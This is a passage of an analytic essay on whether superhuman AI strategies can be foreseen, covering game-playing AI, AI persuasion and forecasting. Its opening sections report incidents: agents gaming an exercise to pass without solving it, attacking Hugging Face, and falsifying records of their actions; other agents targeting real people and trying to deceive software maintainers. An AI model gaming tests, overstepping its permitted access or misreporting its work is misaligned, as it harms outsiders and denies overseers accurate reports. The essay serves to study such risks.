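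Many of the agents were given an exercise that, by mistake, had no solution. They worked together to get a passing score anyway, and within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. But they assumed the automatic scoring program would also check how they got the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

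A forecaster who knew only that the agents were trying to get a passing score would have had trouble predicting the attack, because it also depended on what the agents wrongly assumed about the test. Even after the attack, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

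The investigation's data missed a small part of the activity, and the three researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### What the investigators had not expected

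One of the investigators wrote down what she had got wrong before she started. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five mistakes:

- She had assumed that a few agents were involved, rather than more than a thousand.
- She had read that agents left notes for each other, but thought this might be a garbled account of something ordinary.
- She had thought they wanted the answers to the exercises.
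- She had not expected agents to risk failing their own exercise to get information for the others.
- She had not expected them to make such efforts to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records she and her colleagues examined contained small falsifications.

This is a recollection, like the hide-and-seek researchers' accounts of box surfing, but it is unusually specific and comes from someone whose job is to study such behavior. It also shows how much the success of a forecast depends on how the behavior is described. Cotra writes that six months earlier, a typical published case involved a single agent that changed a test or opened a file of answers. A forecaster who expected more agents to cheat on tests would have been right about the kind of behavior, but could easily have been wrong about every item on Cotra's list.

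People had described this kind of behavior before July. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Years earlier, the programs that deleted the correct answers or won by crashing their opponents had done something similar without anything that deserves to be called planning.

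### Agents that tried to deceive people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident on 28 July. It had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions across ten runs in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people who ran it. One of them noticed and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

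| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are rough at best. Some agents reused things that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond what was permitted in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

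AISI writes that the behavior was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, and that deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical". So this kind of behavior had already been described, but the testers thought it too unlikely to act on. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. They had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. Kasparov made a similar mistake in 1996, when he judged Deep Blue by what he knew of older computers.

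### Making a list of dangers

The record from games gives anyone who lists what could go wrong with a system before it is used good reason to expect gaps. Professionals did not anticipate move 37, though they could see every option on the board, and the designers of hide-and-seek did not anticipate box surfing, though they had programmed the world themselves. A list of real-world dangers will probably have more gaps, because whoever writes it has no complete set of options to start from.

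Games also show that a list of kinds of behavior holds up better than a list of specific instances. An entry written in June 2026 about agents that cheat or deceive when they cannot complete a task would have covered both incidents, but it would not have prepared anyone for 1,200 agents working together. That omission mattered because precautions against a single agent can fail when agents share what they have learned, and records are less useful afterwards if agents have altered them.

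Anyone writing such a list should be more careful with entries about what cannot happen. On a Go server, a program cannot play two moves in a row because the server rejects the second. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, which looks like the same sort of rule, but it depended on shared software that, as far as METR understands, nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Outside games, most such "rules" are assumptions about equipment, and the list should include what happens if they fail.

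Games can't supply the probabilities, partly because the chance of seeing a surprise depends on the number of trials. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs. A test with 122 runs has about a 1.2% chance of revealing it, while a company that runs 30,000 agents has about a 95% chance of seeing it. A clean test is therefore weak evidence about rare behavior in a system that many people will use. This problem is smaller in games, where the designers can run the extra trials overnight.

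Some precautions work without a complete list of possible strategies. AISI now plans to restrict internet access in its exercises, watch agents while they run, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. Restricting access can stop a strategy that nobody has imagined, if the strategy needs that access and the restriction holds. In several of the cases AISI found, no such restriction existed, and the attempt failed only because a person was paying attention.

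## How much room the world leaves for superhuman skill

Extra options help a more skilled player only if some of them work better than what experts already do. If experts already get the best possible result, no strategy, surprising or ordinary, can do better. The argument from surprising moves therefore also requires that human experts fall well short of the best possible result. That gap is the "room" above human skill.

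### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for superhuman skill, since even a superintelligence can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. It could still surprise that person by opening on a side square instead of in the center or a corner, but the game would end in a draw.

Go had a great deal of room for superhuman skill, although this was hard to see in advance. The quality of professional play had been flat since 1950, and a forecaster in 2015 could have taken this as a sign that players were close to the limit. AlphaGo Zero's later results showed that they had stopped improving well below it. In chess, Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* lists the highest human rating ever as 2882 and the best engines as above 3600. The Elo formula gives the human less than 2% of the points at that gap. This figure is rough because humans and engines mostly earn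 their ratings against different opponents.

A player can also have superhuman skill without surprising anyone. A chess program that considered only the moves a grandmaster would consider, but never blundered, would beat every human, and none of its moves would shock a commentator. So when an AI system beats the experts, its win shows that there was room for superhuman skill. But if experts recognize the strategy and could carry it out themselves with more time or more hands, the win is no evidence that superhuman strategies are unforeseeable.

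### Why long-range plans may gain little

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and marketing. But they doubt that it will gain much from "three-dimensional chess", by which they mean long-range strategies too elaborate for people to follow. Their argument goes roughly like this:

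1. The further ahead anyone looks, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can predict.
2. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as the average weather for the time of year.
3. Using a rule of thumb takes little skill, so extra skill brings little benefit at that distance.
4. A superhuman system will therefore have a much larger advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, than in running a company or a country for ten years.
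5. People will have AI tools for the first type of work too. A system with long-term goals of its own would be competing against people who use those tools.

Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who later became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If information processing ability were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

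These scores are weak evidence about superhuman systems. Companies also choose leaders for their experience and connections, and a comparison among humans can't show what happens far outside the human range.

Unpredictability also doesn't necessarily mean that skill gains little, because plans can be adjusted along the way. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, and a chief executive can change the plan every week. If better weekly decisions make one company grow 0.1% faster per week than a rival of the same size, it will be about 68% larger after ten years, even if nobody could have forecast the route it took. That would be a superhuman result, but it would come from hundreds of ordinary decisions, many of which people could check as they went along, rather than from the inscrutable master plan that Barak and Edelman doubt.

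One reader objects in a comment on the essay that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them. But they claim only that the evidence doesn't favor such strategies, not that they are impossible, so they don't have to rule out every one.

They also point out that training gets harder as plans get longer, because a system that reaches a dead end learns little about how to succeed. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of ten-step attempts will avoid one, but only one in 38,000 attempts will if they take a hundred steps. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out long chains of actions, so developers have evidently got around part of this obstacle since 2022. But a week of work on computers is still very different from running a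 company for a decade.

### How many tasks are like chess

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor, divides the limits on human ability into three groups:

- Computational limits, as in chess. People cannot calculate far enough ahead.
- Intrinsic limits, as in writing. Presumably the idea is that no amount of calculation makes a text much better than the best human writing.
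- Knowledge limits, as in medical research. Nobody has the necessary facts until somebody runs the trials.

Thinking faster or more deeply is an obvious advantage only where computation limits performance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "most tasks aren't like chess".

They also made testable predictions. According to a reader who quotes them on their website, AI Snake Oil, they do not expect AI to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams using simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

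Critics reply that people have often mistaken a human limit for a limit of the task. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where human methods had leveled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also disputes that people who use AI will always keep up with AI working alone. Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and an engine play as a team, and for years these teams beat engines playing alone. According to the response, the human was useless by about 2013.

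The critics' examples come from tasks that machines have already mastered, and those tasks share many features, such as a clear score. Protein prediction has one, as chess does, because researchers can compare a predicted shape with a measured one. Games are an even less representative sample. Researchers took up chess partly for its reputation as a test of intellect, but also because it has short rules, a definite winner and unlimited practice games. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Superhuman play in such games is therefore poor evidence about how much room an average human task leaves for superhuman skill.

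AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects more generally, expecting AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years and to become so capable that any list of things they cannot do will be irrelevant. Self-improvement might overcome computational limits and perhaps some knowledge limits. But it would not create room for superhuman skill where there is none, since no amount of it would let a system beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe.

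### Gains from knowledge that earlier people lacked

History is the best evidence that the world leaves more room for skill than experts at any given time suppose. Barak and Edelman themselves note that world output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, as far as such comparisons make sense, and that people achieved this with roughly the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. The best doctors and engineers of 1500 therefore fell far short of the best possible results. Many later methods would also have failed the test for strong uncontainability, as the air conditioner would have in the tenth century.

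Barak and Edelman read this history differently. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was smarter. If they are right, the gains came from knowledge that millions of people built up through centuries of experiments. A very intelligent system would also have to wait for experiments, which fits Narayanan's category of knowledge limits. The history is good evidence that there is room for superhuman skill, but not that a system could reach it quickly by thinking.

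Kaj Sotala answers the argument from unpredictability more directly in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that this doesn't mean humans are near them. His main example is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of world events. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the questions, yet they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. They used methods anyone can understand, such as splitting a question into smaller ones and asking what would have to happen for the answer to be yes.

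So expert performance in intelligence analysis left room for improvement, and ordinary techniques were enough to achieve some of it. Recent contests can help show whether AI is now making similar gains.

### AI against champion debaters

Barak and Edelman were skeptical about superhuman persuasion. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help.

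In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 adults. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

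| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment and the others come from pooled data, so the rows don't add up to exactly the same figure for AI.

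The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

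The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a handicapped AI that had to write about as little and as slowly as the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

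This result suggests that the models won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the handicap and 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. These are correlations between group averages, and the handicap changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show exactly which aspect of volume matters. The chat program may also have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

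Every debater knows the strategy of giving people a lot of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use it because earlier research had found that it worked best.

For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about whether unfamiliar ways to persuade people exist. An AI told to present information has little opportunity to invent another method, and the researchers did not let it improve by trial and error over millions of conversations, the way AlphaZero improved at chess. The tie does suggest that these models had no secret technique that worked at human speed, at least under these instructions.

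The coached debaters also show that foreseeing a strategy may not be enough to match it. They had seen exactly what the AI did and still lost. Go professionals got better by studying with an engine because they could play the moves they had learned, but nobody can learn to type 294 words in a second.

### Donations and fading effects

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, which is another familiar approach.

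This result only partly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Giving away money is against a person's financial interest, but a few pence for children in need is an easy request, very different from getting a bank employee to hand over a password. The result is stronger evidence against their wider claim that few tasks leave much room above human performance, because experts with money at stake clearly lost in an everyday activity.

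The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The effect on donations was no longer detectable for either group.

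### What a perfect forecaster would still get wrong

Forecasting has a clearer limit than persuasion. Forecasters often measure errors with the Brier score, which in its original form runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident one that turns out wrong. If an event has a real chance p of happening and a forecaster gives it the probability f, the score to expect is

expected score = 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)²

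No amount of skill can remove the first term. The second term is the forecaster's own error, so it measures the room for improvement. For a fair coin, a forecast of 50% gives an expected score of 0.5 and leaves no room for improvement. If an event has an 80% chance and the experts say 70%, their expected score is 0.34, while the best possible is 0.32.

Real events are more complicated than coins because p depends on what the forecaster could find out. Suppose experts correctly give a 60% chance to each of many elections. Their expected score is 0.48, and they could not do better with the information they have. Now suppose someone with better polling data can divide these elections into two equal groups, with chances of 90% and 30%. That forecaster's expected score is 0.30, so some of what looked like pure chance to the experts was due to their lack of information.

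The main difficulty with claims that human forecasters are near an irreducible level of error is that this level may be far higher for people who read newspapers than for a system that reads everything. We can find out only by seeing whether any person or system does better.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI forecasters improved quickly. Every quarter, the forecasting website Metaculus compared teams of professional forecasters with teams of the best AI programs. A negative score means the programs did worse than the professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the programs' score for the second quarter of 2025 as −20.0, and their scores for the previous three quarters were also negative. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

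The change came sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AI programs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

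Both results warrant caution. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with superforecasters' answers from a single round in 2024. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says AI is now close to human performance, but calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Neither result tests Narayanan and Kapoor's full prediction, which concerns teams of trained people with tools. The prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025, but nobody has clearly refuted it.

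Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are a harder standard. *The copier line* examined 527 entries on ForecastBench and found that 442 did significantly worse than copying the market price. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. However, Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. People heard about this return because it was exceptional, the sixth-best in the site's history, so it isn't good evidence of how AI traders do on average.

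### How the forecasting programs win

The programs' methods are familiar. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one of the leading systems, Cassi, as a sequence of steps:

1. It divides the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It collects recent information and discards whatever is out of date or irrelevant.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

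Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a program from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The program read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five. Its reasons were that scientists would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, finish their trials in time and persuade people to use the product. Human superforecasters did much the same by hand. A human expert might disagree with the number but could easily follow the reasons.

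Telling the Future argues that the programs' judgment is generally worse than a good human forecaster's, but that they make up for it by doing in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Any diligent person could have done either, but few would have bothered for a single tournament question.

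The companies can give a program only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, change the program's instructions and ask again. People can't practice this way because they can't forget what happened. The technique is the closest thing forecasting has to AlphaZero's practice games, and it could eventually produce methods that nobody expected. So far, the published descriptions suggest that it mainly improves how the programs search and what they read.

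As with persuasion, AI seems to have caught up in forecasting by applying known methods faster and more cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that the next year or two will show whether AI levels off near the best humans or moves far beyond them. A large lead would prove there was a lot of room above the best humans, but someone would still have to examine how the programs used it.

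### Business and war

Planning requires conditional forecasts, unlike most tournament questions. A chief executive wants to know what will happen to sales if the company cuts its prices, and a general wants to know what the enemy will do if the army crosses a river. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them. This lag fits Barak and Edelman's view, though the gap may close as it did for ordinary questions.

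Sotala cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on where experience produces real skill. They think that individual share prices and long-term political events have almost no regularities to learn, but that war resembles poker, in that luck matters a great deal and the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. If so, war has room for superior skill. Libratus's overbets showed that poker had room for unfamiliar strategies too. Large differences in resources can still decide a war, much as a handicap can decide an odds game.

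Poker players play thousands of hands and learn the result of each within minutes, but generals fight few wars, and chief executives may wait years to find out whether a strategy worked, if they ever do. With so little feedback, even experienced people may fall far short of the best possible result without knowing it. An AI system would have the same difficulty learning which of its ideas were better.
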